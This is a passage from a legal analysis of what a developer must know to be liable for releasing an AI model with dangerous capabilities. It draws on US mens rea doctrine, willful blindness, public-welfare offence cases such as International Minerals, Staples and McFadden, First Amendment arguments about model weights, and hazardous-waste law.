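# What a developer must know to be liable for releasing an AI model with dangerous capabilities

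## What "knowing" can mean when a developer releases a model

Criminal law generally punishes people only for acts they commit with a blameworthy state of mind. Lawyers call this mental element *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", and it varies by offence. A thief must intend to keep the goods, for example, while a driver can be guilty of speeding without noticing. Legislators who want to penalise the release of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) models must also choose which mental state to require. A company may know that its model can help someone make a biological weapon without knowing that a statute covers the model, and it may know both without expecting anyone to get hurt.

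A model is a trained AI system. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A developer releases a model by making it available to others, either through a hosted service that keeps the weights on the developer's own computers or by publishing the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer cannot take them back. Before a release, developers may run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

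### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a statute regulates AI models above a certain threshold of dangerous capability. A developer tests its new model and finds that it gives novices substantial help with dangerous biology. The developer nonetheless believes the model falls below the threshold, and it publishes the weights. It knows of no malicious user. A year later, someone uses the model in an attack.

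These facts do not show why the developer believed what it did about the threshold. It may have mismeasured the model or misread the statute, and courts treat those errors differently.

### Four mental states, and strict liability

Judges and legislatures long described guilty minds with a jumble of adverbs, such as "corruptly", "maliciously" and "wantonly". A federal commission found 78 different terms in the main criminal title of the US Code alone, according to *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), an overview for Congress. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template for state legislatures, cut the list to purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of 25 states whose provisions show the Code's influence. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* follows the Code's wording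 closely but uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely". Congress never adopted the Code, and federal criminal statutes still have no uniform definitions of mental states, though federal courts sometimes look to the Code for guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026).

The definitions change depending on whether the issue is a fact that already exists or a result still to come.

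| Mental state | About an existing fact | About a result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Is aware of the fact, or believes or hopes that it exists | Has the conscious object of causing the result |
| Knowledge | Is aware of the fact, or of a high probability of it, unless the person actually believes the opposite | Is aware that the result is practically certain |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the fact exists | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the result will follow |
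| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk | Should be aware of such a risk |
| Strict liability | No mental state | No mental state |

The Congressional Research Service illustrates the four levels of culpability with baseball fans drinking on a rooftop. One throws a glass at a rival supporter below, hoping to hit him (purpose). Another drops a glass into the crowd, nearly sure it will hit someone, though that isn't the goal (knowledge). A third sets a glass on the ledge, aware that somebody may well knock it off (recklessness). A fourth does the same without thinking of the danger, though a reasonable person would have (negligence).

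Knowledge is harder to establish for results than for existing facts. A developer can know that its model has a capability on strong but incomplete evidence, but it knows that an attack will follow only if it regards the attack as practically certain. For existing facts, the line between knowledge and recklessness is blurry. Foster reports that legal scholars complain that the line depends on the difference between a "high probability" and a "substantial risk", neither of which the Code defines numerically. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about threatening messages, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) nevertheless saw a wider gap between knowledge and recklessness than between purpose and knowledge. The Court described a knowing person as aware that harm is coming and a reckless person as too little concerned about a risk.

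Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable and that disregarding it be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew. A developer could therefore admit that it saw the danger but argue that the benefits of releasing open weights justified the risk. Juries can be receptive to manufacturers. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on crimes involving generative AI, describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

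Negligence in the Code likewise means a gross departure from reasonable care, which is more than a plaintiff normally has to show in a civil negligence suit. Some statutes also use the phrase "reason to know". Someone has reason to know something if they have facts from which a reasonable person would infer it, whether or not they inferred it themselves.

Strict liability requires no proof of a mental state. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code limits it to minor offences, called violations, and to statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. Federal courts have accepted weaker mental-state requirements for "public welfare" offences, which involve dangerous goods and activities. Foster explains that even in these cases, defendants must at least know that they are dealing with something dangerous. The Supreme Court applied this idea to sulfuric acid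 in *International Minerals* (1971).

### A separate requirement for each element

The Code replaced the idea that an offence has a single state of mind with a separate inquiry into the defendant's state of mind for each element. The elements are the things the prosecution must prove: the defendant's conduct, the circumstances around it, and sometimes a result. Federal courts generally work the same way. Foster gives the example of the federal sex-trafficking statute, under which a defendant must knowingly recruit someone but need only recklessly disregard the fact that the recruit is under 18. Australia has put the principle into legislation. The Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, *Commonwealth Criminal Code*, sets out a provision under which different physical elements may carry different fault elements, or none.

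Many statutes are drafted less precisely. For example, a statute might make it a crime "knowingly to release a covered model without a permit". "Knowingly" might apply only to the release, or also to the capabilities that make the model a covered one, the legal fact that it is covered, or the missing permit. Under the Code, a stated mental state applies to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. If the statute specifies no mental state, the minimum is recklessness. Foster illustrates the first rule with a crime of knowingly killing a house pigeon, where the prosecution would have to prove that the defendant knew what kind of bird it was.

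Federal courts reach similar results by presuming that Congress wanted a guilty mind for each element that separates criminal from innocent conduct. Developers release models lawfully all the time, so merely knowing about the release would do little to separate the two. It is harder to say which further fact makes a release wrongful, and there are several candidates.

### Six things a developer might know

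1. That it is releasing a model. A company that publishes weights on purpose plainly knows this. A company whose employee leaves the weights on an open server may not.

2. What the model can do. This is knowledge of the model's general character, in ordinary terms and apart from any legal category. It takes more than having the test results on file. In obscenity cases, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Counterman*, a distributor must be aware of the "character and nature" of the material and not simply of its contents. By analogy, a developer would have to grasp what its evaluation scores mean. Just Security points to a difficulty for prosecutors here, since models may show capabilities that surprise their own makers.

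3. That the capability meets a legal definition. The developer knows that its model is, say, a "frontier model" under the statute, or that it crosses the threshold.

4. That the release is unpermitted. The developer knows that it needs a licence it does not have, or that the law forbids the release outright. Statutes that punish only "willful" violations usually require this awareness of illegality. Just Security names copyright and export controls as areas where they do. The Code is an exception: under it, acting knowingly is normally enough for willfulness.

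5. That the release endangers people. The developer understands that publication exposes others to a serious danger, whether or not the danger ever materialises.

6. That a particular harm will follow. The developer foresees, as practically certain, an attack of the kind that happens.

The outcome of a case can depend on whether the law requires knowledge of a danger or knowledge of a harm. Just Security recounts *People v. Knoller*, a California prosecution over two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. The owner had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had threatened people or other animals or been out of control about 30 times. The trial judge thought that murder required her to know of a high probability that someone would die. The Court of Appeal thought it enough that she consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The state's Supreme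 Court chose a standard between the two, requiring awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life. None of these standards required prosecutors to show that she foresaw that particular attack on that neighbour.

A legislature can therefore change what "knowing" requires by changing which element of the offence it applies to. A developer that is aware of the danger acts knowingly if the offence is endangering people, but normally only recklessly if the offence is causing deaths.

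### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

A mistake is a defence when it means that the defendant lacked the required state of mind. Suppose a developer honestly believes, because of a scoring error, that its model failed a biology test it actually passed. This mistake of fact defeats a charge that requires knowledge of the capability, even if the developer was careless, but a grossly careless mistake is no defence if the offence requires only negligence.

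Mistakes of law are usually no defence. Under the Code, a defendant need not know that the conduct is an offence, or know the "existence, meaning or application" of the law that defines it, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had never heard of the statute.

Ignorance of the law can excuse a defendant, however, when an element of the crime is itself a legal fact. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, lost his university place because of poor grades, and later fired two guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing firearms. The trial judge told the jury the government did not have to prove Rehaif knew his status. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019) and reversed the decision upholding his conviction. The majority distinguished ignorance of the criminal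 prohibition, which is no excuse, from a mistake about a "collateral" legal matter that leaves the defendant misunderstanding what he is doing. It relied on *Liparota* (1985), in which the government had to prove that a man who misused food stamps knew the regulations did not authorise the use.

In drug law, the line between knowing the facts and knowing the law can be narrow. Little's *The required mens rea for federal narcotics offenses is getting clearer* analyses *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned "bath salts", drugs that federal law bans because they resemble listed substances in chemical structure and effect. Prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the features that made it so, even if he did not know its legal status. Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity is always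 enough, and asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is controlled. Little, who teaches criminal law, did not know that it was hydrocodone, and thinks the Court left unresolved whether knowing a drug's identity is always enough.

A mistaken belief about a capability threshold could be a mistake of fact or of law. If the developer mismeasured the model, the mistake is one of fact. If it measured correctly but misread the statute, a prosecutor would argue that it misunderstood the law defining the offence, which is no excuse. The defence would cite *Liparota*, where the legal status was also part of the charged statute and the government still had to prove that the defendant knew of it. The statute's wording will probably matter more than any general principle. A statute that lists the dangerous capabilities leaves less room for that argument than one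 that punishes whoever "knowingly releases a covered model".

The Code also gives a defence to a defendant who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong, but the defendant has to prove the defence. A developer can seek such a statement before releasing a model, for example by asking the responsible agency for a formal interpretation.

### Willful blindness

Developers decide which tests to run, so making liability depend on knowledge gives them a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. Courts faced this problem long ago in other trades and developed the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

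The leading modern American statement comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a dispute about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB, which resold them in the United States. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, a claim that requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe.

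The Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices rejected the lower court's test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", as too loose, because a known risk is less than a high probability and indifference involves no active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because the Court could see no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

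This test is stricter than the Code's, which requires awareness of a high probability but not deliberate avoidance. The avoidance requirement matters a good deal for AI developers. A company that never thought to test for biological capabilities is at most negligent or reckless, but one that sees early results pointing strongly to such a capability and cancels the evaluation that would confirm it is much closer to Pentalpha's position.

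Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness "is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He reasoned that a person can think something is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also objected that the Court, in a civil case and without hearing from criminal defence lawyers, seemed to endorse the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* also treats the ruling as potentially applying to all those crimes. Kennedy's approach might have changed fewer outcomes than his tone suggests, because he accepted that juries may infer actual knowledge from efforts to avoid evidence.

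### Different proof in civil and criminal courts

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offense, including the defendant's mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* quote the Supreme Court's explanation that a weaker standard would leave people unsure whether the state was condemning the innocent, and that nobody going about ordinary business could feel secure. A civil plaintiff usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). The stake is usually money, and an error against the plaintiff is roughly as bad as one against the defendant.

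Civil claims also often require a less culpable state of mind. People injured in an attack could sue the developer for negligence without proving that it knew anything about the attacker. According to Just Security, a prosecutor who charged the developer with aiding the attack would ordinarily have to prove that it acted with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Some civil statutes do require knowledge, as the patent law in *Global-Tech* did, but plaintiffs need to prove it only to the lower civil standard.

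In either court, the evidence of knowledge is mostly circumstantial. In *McFadden*, the Supreme Court gave concealment and evasive behaviour as examples. Knowledge is harder to establish for a company because the court must also decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The engineer who ran the biology tests and the executive who approved the release may be different people.

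## The sulfuric acid case of 1971 and its later limits

In the leading American case on what a handler of dangerous goods must know, federal prosecutors charged International Minerals & Chemical Corporation with shipping sulfuric acid and hydrofluosilicic acid across state lines without the required classification, "Corrosive Liquid", on the shipping papers. The company mainly made and shipped chemicals and fertilisers. At oral argument, the government's lawyer explained that the papers tell the carrier which warning signs to put on the truck, and that they travel in the cab so that anyone dealing with a crash or a fire can quickly find out what is on board (transcript, *United States of America vs International Minerals & Chemical Corporation*, 1971).

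An agency wrote the labelling rule under authority from Congress to regulate the safe transport of corrosive liquids. Congress had set a penalty of up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for whoever "knowingly violates any such regulation". The prosecutors alleged that the company knowingly omitted the classification, but not that it knew a regulation required one. A federal judge in Ohio thought they had to allege both and dismissed the case before trial.

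### The majority's reasoning

In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971), even the government accepted that the company had to know it was shipping a dangerous material. The parties disputed whether the company also had to know of the regulation, and six Supreme Court justices held that it did not.

Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, treated the word "regulations" as shorthand for the acts that the regulations forbid, so "knowingly violates any such regulation" means roughly "knowingly ships acid without writing 'Corrosive Liquid' on the papers". The government's lawyer had made the same point at argument. He said that if Congress had written the labelling duty into the statute, prosecutors would clearly have had to prove only knowledge of the facts, and that the same should hold when Congress leaves the details to an agency. Douglas added that the rule that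 ignorance of the law is no excuse covers properly published regulations as well as statutes.

He also made an argument about fairness. Where people deal in dangerous products or "obnoxious waste materials", regulation is so likely that anyone who knows what they are handling "must be presumed to be aware of the regulation". A defendant can often rebut a presumption with evidence, but evidence of ignorance would not have helped this company, because knowledge of the regulation was not an element of the offence. The passage makes more sense as an argument that convicting someone who did not know the rule can still be fair, because they knew enough to look it up.

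Under the opinion, a person who thought in good faith that he was shipping distilled water, when he was actually shipping acid, would commit no offence. At oral argument, Chief Justice Burger had asked about a company that loaded acid into its olive oil tank cars by mistake. The government's lawyer agreed that the company would have a defence if the jury believed its account, and a very strong one if the shipping papers listed the cargo as olive oil.

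Douglas's other reservation was that agencies may also regulate pencils, dental floss and paper clips, and that convicting people over such products without proof of a guilty mind on every element might violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The Court had already enforced a limit of this kind in *Lambert v. California* (1957), which Snyder (2001) describes in *Back to Reality*. The justices struck down an ordinance requiring people with criminal convictions to register with the police when they came to town, because nothing showed that a newcomer would probably know of it. The argument has rarely helped regulated businesses. Cooney, Starr and colleagues (1995), in *Criminal Enforcement of Environmental Laws*, reported that no court had ever overturned an environmental conviction on this ground.

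### Narcotics and hand grenades

The ruling relied on two earlier decisions. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), prosecutors charged the defendants with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the official order form. The defendants objected that prosecutors had not alleged that they knew what they were selling. The Supreme Court upheld the indictment anyway. It reasoned that Congress wanted every drug dealer to "ascertain at his peril" whether the law covered his goods, and had judged the danger to innocent buyers worse than the possible injustice to an innocent seller.

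A few weeks before the acid case, the Court decided *United States v. Freed*, which was about unregistered hand grenades. The defendant knew they were grenades, but the government did not have to prove he knew they were unregistered, because hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades "is not an innocent act".

*Balint* is the harshest of these decisions. Read literally, it allows a seller to be convicted even if he does not know what he is selling, so he could not use the distilled water defence. The Court has since read it less strictly, as requiring the seller to know that he was selling drugs, but not that they were "narcotics" within the statute.

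### Justice Stewart's dissent

Justice Stewart, joined by Justices Harlan and Brennan, read the statute literally and thought nobody could knowingly violate a regulation they had never heard of. He borrowed an example from Judge Magruder, who had read the same statute this way in 1955. Someone charged with "knowingly" selling adulterated milk need only know that the milk is adulterated, but someone charged with knowingly violating a regulation must also know about the regulation. Magruder had added that Congress could remove the word "knowingly" if it made enforcement too hard.

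In 1960 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then wrote the transport rules, asked Congress to do this. As an alternative, it proposed punishing anyone who broke the rules "being aware that" the Commission had issued safety regulations. The Senate passed the alternative. The House rejected it, saying it might create almost absolute liability, and restored "knowingly". The Senate agreed three days later. Stewart accused the majority of giving the executive branch what Congress had explicitly denied it.

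Douglas replied that the House had rejected strict liability, and that his reading did not impose it because a shipper still had to know the facts. He also noted that the House committee wanted to preserve existing case law but did not make clear which case it meant. The record looks too thin to prove that Congress wanted ignorance of the rules to be a defence. But the company's lawyer had pointed out at argument that the government's reading would convict a shipper who had no idea that any regulations existed. Even the Senate version, which the House thought too harsh, would have spared him.

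Stewart also argued that the decision would in practice affect only the casual shipper, who might send one regulated article in a lifetime and would naturally expect the carrier to handle the labeling. The law already required carriers' employees to know the regulations, and juries would readily infer that regular shippers knew them too. The casual shipper now faced up to a year in prison, and Douglas's remark about pencils would not help if the article were acid.

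A company that trains large AI models, with its lawyers and safety staff, resembles the regular shipper. A student who takes a published model, trains it a little further on specialised data and uploads the result is much closer to Stewart's casual shipper. If a statute on model releases copied the 1971 wording, the company would probably be liable under either opinion, while the student's liability could depend on which one the court followed.

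### Food stamps and a modified rifle

In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court faced a similar drafting problem with a harmless product. A federal statute punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired or possessed food stamps "in any manner not authorized" by the statute or the regulations. Frank Liparota co-owned a Chicago sandwich shop that was not authorised to accept food stamps. He bought some from an undercover agent at well below face value, once paying $300 for $500 worth. The majority observed that a food stamp "can hardly be compared to a hand grenade" and held that the government had to prove he knew the purchases were unauthorised. Otherwise the statute would make criminals of blameless people, such as someone who received stamps in the post by mistake and threw them away.

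Justice White dissented, using much the same reasoning as the 1971 majority. The regulations barred buying tobacco with food stamps. If Congress had created a separate crime of "knowingly" using stamps to buy cigarettes, White wrote, no shopper could escape conviction by saying he thought cigarettes were eligible, and drafting the law more compactly should not change that. White and Burger had both been in the 1971 majority, while Brennan, who wrote *Liparota*, had joined Stewart's dissent. Justices Marshall and Blackmun were in the majority both times, which suggests that the difference between acid and food stamps mattered more to them than the statutes' grammar.

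Cooney and colleagues argue that the Court never justified sorting statutes into categories by its own sense of what is dangerous, and that it gave lower courts little guidance on how to do so. They point out that the federal water pollution statute covers heat and sand as well as known carcinogens, so a light knowledge requirement that suits some pollutants may end up applying to all of them. A statute covering every AI model above a certain size would have the same problem, because only some large models would be dangerous.

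*Liparota* did not make prosecution especially hard. The government did not have to show that the defendant knew of any particular regulation, and a jury could infer knowledge from the discount, the use of a back room, and the word "nontransferable," which the government said appeared on the stamps.

*Staples v. United States* (1994) involved an undeniably dangerous item. Agents searching Staples's home found an AR-15, a civilian rifle that normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Someone had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from a military M-16, and when the agents tested the gun, it fired more than once per pull. That made it a machine gun, which federal law requires owners to register. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that Staples knew he had a dangerous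 device of a kind that would alert a person to likely regulation, and the jury convicted him.

The instruction resembled Douglas's presumption, which the Supreme Court refused to apply to guns. The government had to prove that Staples knew of the characteristics that made his rifle a machine gun. The majority reasoned that some dangerous things are "so commonplace and generally available" that owning them does not put anyone on notice. About half of American homes contained a gun, and in most states buying a rifle gave the buyer no more warning than buying a car. Heavy regulation was not enough either, because the Court doubted that Congress would want to imprison a driver whose exhaust emissions had, without the driver's knowledge, risen above the legal limit between inspections. Staples faced up to ten years in prison, which was another reason to require fuller knowledge.

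The justices accepted that machine guns, sawed-off shotguns and artillery pieces might well arouse the same suspicion as grenades. But that suspicion applies only to an owner who knows he has such a weapon, and Staples said he did not.

### Age, immigration status and prescriptions

Later in 1994, *United States v. X-Citement Video* concerned a statute against distributing sexual films of minors. In the most natural grammatical reading, "knowingly" applied to distributing the films but not to the performer's age. The Court applied it to age as well, because the performer's age separates the crime from a lawful trade. Foster cites the case for the presumption that a guilty mind is required for each element that separates criminal from innocent conduct, and adds that courts can find it difficult to identify those elements.

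*Rehaif* (2019), the case of the former student who fired guns at a shooting range, is harder to reconcile with the 1971 ruling because the penalty provision used almost the same words, "knowingly violates". The Court nevertheless required proof that Rehaif knew his immigration status. It distinguished the public welfare cases partly because they carried minor penalties, while Rehaif faced up to ten years in prison. Douglas's narrower point, that ignorance of the prohibition itself is no excuse, survived.

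*Ruan v. United States* (2022) involved opioids, which are both dangerous and tightly regulated. Juries had convicted two doctors of prescribing them outside proper medical practice. Federal law forbids distributing these drugs "except as authorized", and doctors are authorised to prescribe them only for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The Supreme Court held that once a defendant produces some evidence of authorisation, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally acted without it. Every doctor knows that opioids are dangerous, but prescribing them is ordinary medical work, so knowing the danger is not evidence of guilt.

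An AI licensing scheme could put developers in the same position as the doctors in *Ruan*. Under the reasoning in that case, if a licensed company released a powerful model and honestly believed its licence allowed it to, proof that the company knew the model was dangerous would probably not be enough to convict it.

### The two routes in *McFadden*

A list of banned drugs goes out of date as soon as a chemist alters a molecule, and a list of banned AI models would likely have the same problem. Congress therefore extended the drug ban to "analogues", substances that are "substantially similar" to a listed drug in structure and effect. A legislature could similarly regulate future AI models by describing dangerous capabilities instead of naming products. *McFadden* (2015) shows what "knowingly" might require under such a law.

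The Court reasoned from grammar that "knowingly" applied to the thing sold as well as to the selling, so prosecutors had to show that Stephen McFadden knew more about his bath salts than that he was selling them. They could show either that he knew the substance's legal status or that he knew the features that gave it that status.

Prosecutors can use the status route even if the seller doesn't know which substance he has. Little gives the example of someone told by federal drug officials that his bath salts are illegal analogues. A seller who has never heard of the Analogue Act can still be convicted under the features route.

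The Court rejected the government's easier test, under which a defendant would need to know only that some state or federal law regulated the substance. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015), the Court held that a defendant who knows only the substance's legal status must know that it is controlled under the federal drug statutes. The Court also rejected McFadden's harder test, distinguishing *Staples* by the wording of the two statutes. Little reads the decision as not requiring a dealer to know the substance's chemical structure. But it is hard to see how anyone could know that two molecules are substantially similar without knowing something about their structure, so the features route may be difficult to use against sellers who are not chemists. Prosecutors can still rely on circumstantial evidence,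 such as the seller's knowledge that the product causes a high or that customs officers would seize it.

The features route fits the usual meaning of "knowingly". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Court explained that "knowingly" ordinarily requires knowledge of the facts, while "willfully" required knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. It noted that *Liparota* might be an exception. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, later compared *McFadden* with the federal computer-crime statute, which punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation. It favoured the majority's approach over that of Chief Justice Roberts, who wanted proof in every case that the defendant knew the drug was controlled. According to the blog, his approach risked reading "intentionally" as "willfully".

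*McFadden* requires more knowledge than the 1971 acid case, in which it was enough to know that the goods were dangerous in the ordinary sense. Under *McFadden*, a seller of analogues must know either the substance's legal status or the particular features that give it that status.

Under the status route, an AI developer would have the required knowledge if it had a letter from the regulator saying its model is covered, even if nobody at the company had looked at the test results. Under the features route, it would have that knowledge if it knew its model met the statutory criteria, even if it had never read the statute. How easily prosecutors could use the features route would depend on the criteria. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it used to train a model, but whether the model gives "substantial" help to a novice is a matter of judgement, and a developer could sincerely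 judge it wrongly. The same is true of whether two drugs are "substantially similar".

### Whether model weights are like acid or like rifles

A court's view of whether people who release AI models should expect regulation would depend largely on which models it considered. Under *Staples*, judges identify a general class of items whose possession would alert people to regulation. AI models as a whole look like guns in general, or something even more innocent, because people use them lawfully for translation, programming and homework, but models that give novices substantial help with biological weapons look more like machine guns.

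Prosecutors would naturally choose the narrower class, but they could then use the acid rule only against a developer that knew its model belonged to that class, and therefore knew of the dangerous capability. The rule would relieve prosecutors of proving that the developer knew the legal threshold or the permit requirement, but they would still have to prove that it knew what the model could do.

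The argument for treating such weights like acid is fairly good when the defendant built the model. The Court counted sulfuric acid as dangerous even though industry lawfully ships it in large quantities, so widespread lawful use does not settle the matter. The objection that weights harm nobody until a criminal misuses them also fails, since the same is largely true of grenades. Snyder distinguishes *Liparota* and *Staples* because they concerned individuals not engaged in significant commercial enterprise, whereas most environmental defendants run businesses that decide how to handle hazardous materials. That description fits the gun owner in *Staples* better than the restaurateur in *Liparota*, who bought food stamps at a discount, but it would certainly separate a large AI company from both.

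The defence has good arguments too. Everyone knows that acid burns, but nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at a file of numbers. The Court worried in *Staples* about a person who inherits a rifle, leaves it in the attic and never learns that it fires automatically. Someone who hosts copies of other people's models could be just as ignorant. A model may also be harmless when it changes hands and become dangerous after someone else retrains it, as a gun owner can turn a semi-automatic rifle into a machine gun. And almost any capable general-purpose model will give some help with biology, as textbooks do, so whether a model is "dangerous" may be a matter of degree that a developer can easily misjudge.

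The severity of the penalty also matters. The acid company's offence carried at most a year in prison. If a statute carried ten years, developers could argue, as the defendants successfully did in *Staples* and *Rehaif*, that such a severe penalty suggests a stricter knowledge requirement. However, lower courts have applied the 1971 reasoning to hazardous waste felonies.

The acid comparison seems right for a company that has tested its own model and found a serious weapons capability. It is much weaker for people who later share the model, since they may have good reason to think it is ordinary software.

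### Weights as expression

A developer could argue that publishing weights, unlike handling acid or grenades, is a form of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Older software cases give this argument some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The *Corley* reasoning probably suits weights better, because they are less readable than source code and people publish them mainly so that others can run them. In the developer's favor, researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and a language model's output is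 mostly text.

If model weights count as speech, the Constitution may require a minimum mental state for liability. Colorado convicted Billy Counterman for sending hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he did not know, without proving that he understood how threatening they were. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state had to prove he was at least reckless about whether the messages would be taken as threats of violence. The majority feared that people would censor their own lawful speech if they could go to prison for misjudging how others would take it. It declined to require purpose or knowledge because it thought that would leave too many real threats unpunished.

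By analogy, an offence of releasing a dangerous model would be vulnerable to challenge if it imposed strict liability or required only negligence. An offence that required the developer to know of the capability, or to disregard an obvious risk of it, would already meet the *Counterman* standard. The decision does not suggest that a speaker must also know which legal category the speech falls into. A developer might argue that publishing a tool others may misuse should be treated under the stricter rule for incitement, which requires intent. Prosecutors would reply that weights function as a tool and do not urge anyone to do anything.

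Treating an item as expression also directly weakens the 1971 presumption. In *X-Citement Video*, the Court noted that people do not generally expect the contents of films and magazines to be strictly regulated, and that First Amendment protections rest on the assumption that they are not. A developer that persuaded a court to treat model weights as a publication could therefore argue that it had no reason to check whether a rule applied.

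### Applying the cases to the invented developer

Suppose that a statute punishes whoever "knowingly releases a covered model", and that a developer knows its model is dangerous but wrongly believes the model falls below the statutory threshold. Whether the developer is liable depends on what the court decides "knowingly" covers and on why the developer made its mistake.

| What the developer must have known | If it mismeasured the model | If it misread the statute |
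|---|---|---|
| That the model was dangerous in ordinary terms, as in *International Minerals* | Liable | Liable |
| The features that put the model over the threshold, as in *Staples* | Not liable | Liable |
| That the release was unauthorised, as in *Liparota* and *Ruan* | Not liable | Not liable |

*McFadden* leads to the same results as *Staples* here, because a developer that sincerely thinks its model is exempt does not know the model's legal status. The results would differ if the regulator had told the developer that the model was covered and the developer had published it without checking the measurements, because under *McFadden* knowing the legal status would be enough.

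The distilled water defence would not help the developer under the first row, because the developer knew the model was dangerous and misjudged only the degree, much like a shipper who knows that the tank contains acid but thinks it too dilute to need a label. The developer's not knowing of any malicious user would not matter under any of the three readings, since none of them requires the defendant to have expected anyone to get hurt.

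A court applying the more recent decisions to a crime with a long prison term would probably choose the second row. Under *Staples* and *Rehaif*, knowledge of a general danger is unlikely to be enough when the sentence is severe, and "covered model" refers to features that the statute defines. The developer that mismeasured its model would then have a defence, though it would have to explain why it had not realised the mistake from its own results. The developer that misread the statute would probably be guilty, unless the offence depended on acting without authorisation, in which case it would have a real chance of acquittal under *Liparota* and *Ruan*. For a minor offence with a small fine, the 1971 rule could still apply in full, and both developers would then be convicted.

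## Hazardous waste and water pollution: what polluters must know

The acid case of 1971 concerned a minor offence, but lower federal courts later applied its reasoning to felonies, mostly under two statutes. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) covers hazardous waste, and the Clean Water Act covers discharges into rivers, lakes and the sea. Both require permits and define what they cover in technical terms that many polluters have never read. A licensing law for AI models would probably have the same features.

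### The hazardous waste offence

Congress passed RCRA in 1976 so that regulators could track hazardous waste from the factory to its final disposal. Anyone who runs a site that treats, stores or disposes of such waste needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or an authorised state. The main criminal provision, 42 U.S.C. §6928(d), punishes anyone who "knowingly treats, stores, or disposes of any hazardous waste" covered by EPA's rules, either "without a permit under this subchapter" or "in knowing violation of any material condition or requirement of such permit". A separate paragraph covers anyone who "knowingly transports" hazardous waste "to a facility which does not have a permit". According to Judge Campbell (1991) in *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Company*, these offences carry up to five years in prison and fines of up to $50,000 for each day of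 violation, doubled after a first conviction.

Waste is legally hazardous if EPA lists it by name or if it has a hazardous characteristic, such as being easy to ignite. A liquid waste counts as easy to ignite if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour will catch fire, is below 140°F.

Congress chose not to define "knowingly" for these offences. As Judge Kravitch (1986) noted in *United States v. Hayes International Corporation*, a Senate report left it to the courts, which had to decide whether a defendant must know what the waste is, that regulations classify it as hazardous, and that a permit is missing. A defendant need not have an evil purpose. *Hazardous Waste*, a law-firm article, reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treats the offence as one of general intent, so a defendant could not argue that diminished mental capacity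 kept him from forming a purpose beyond the act itself.

### Knowing what the waste is

Workers at a vehicle repair company in New Jersey drained used degreasers into a tank and pumped them into a trench that led to a creek. The company pleaded guilty, but a foreman and a service manager contested the charges. Prosecutors argued that the word "knowingly" in the statute applied only to handling the waste, so they did not have to prove that the men knew it was hazardous. Judge Sloviter (1984), in *United States v. Johnson & Towers, Inc*, replied that this would make the word an "almost meaningless addition", since people rarely dispose of waste without noticing. At a minimum, the defendants had to know that the material was hazardous.

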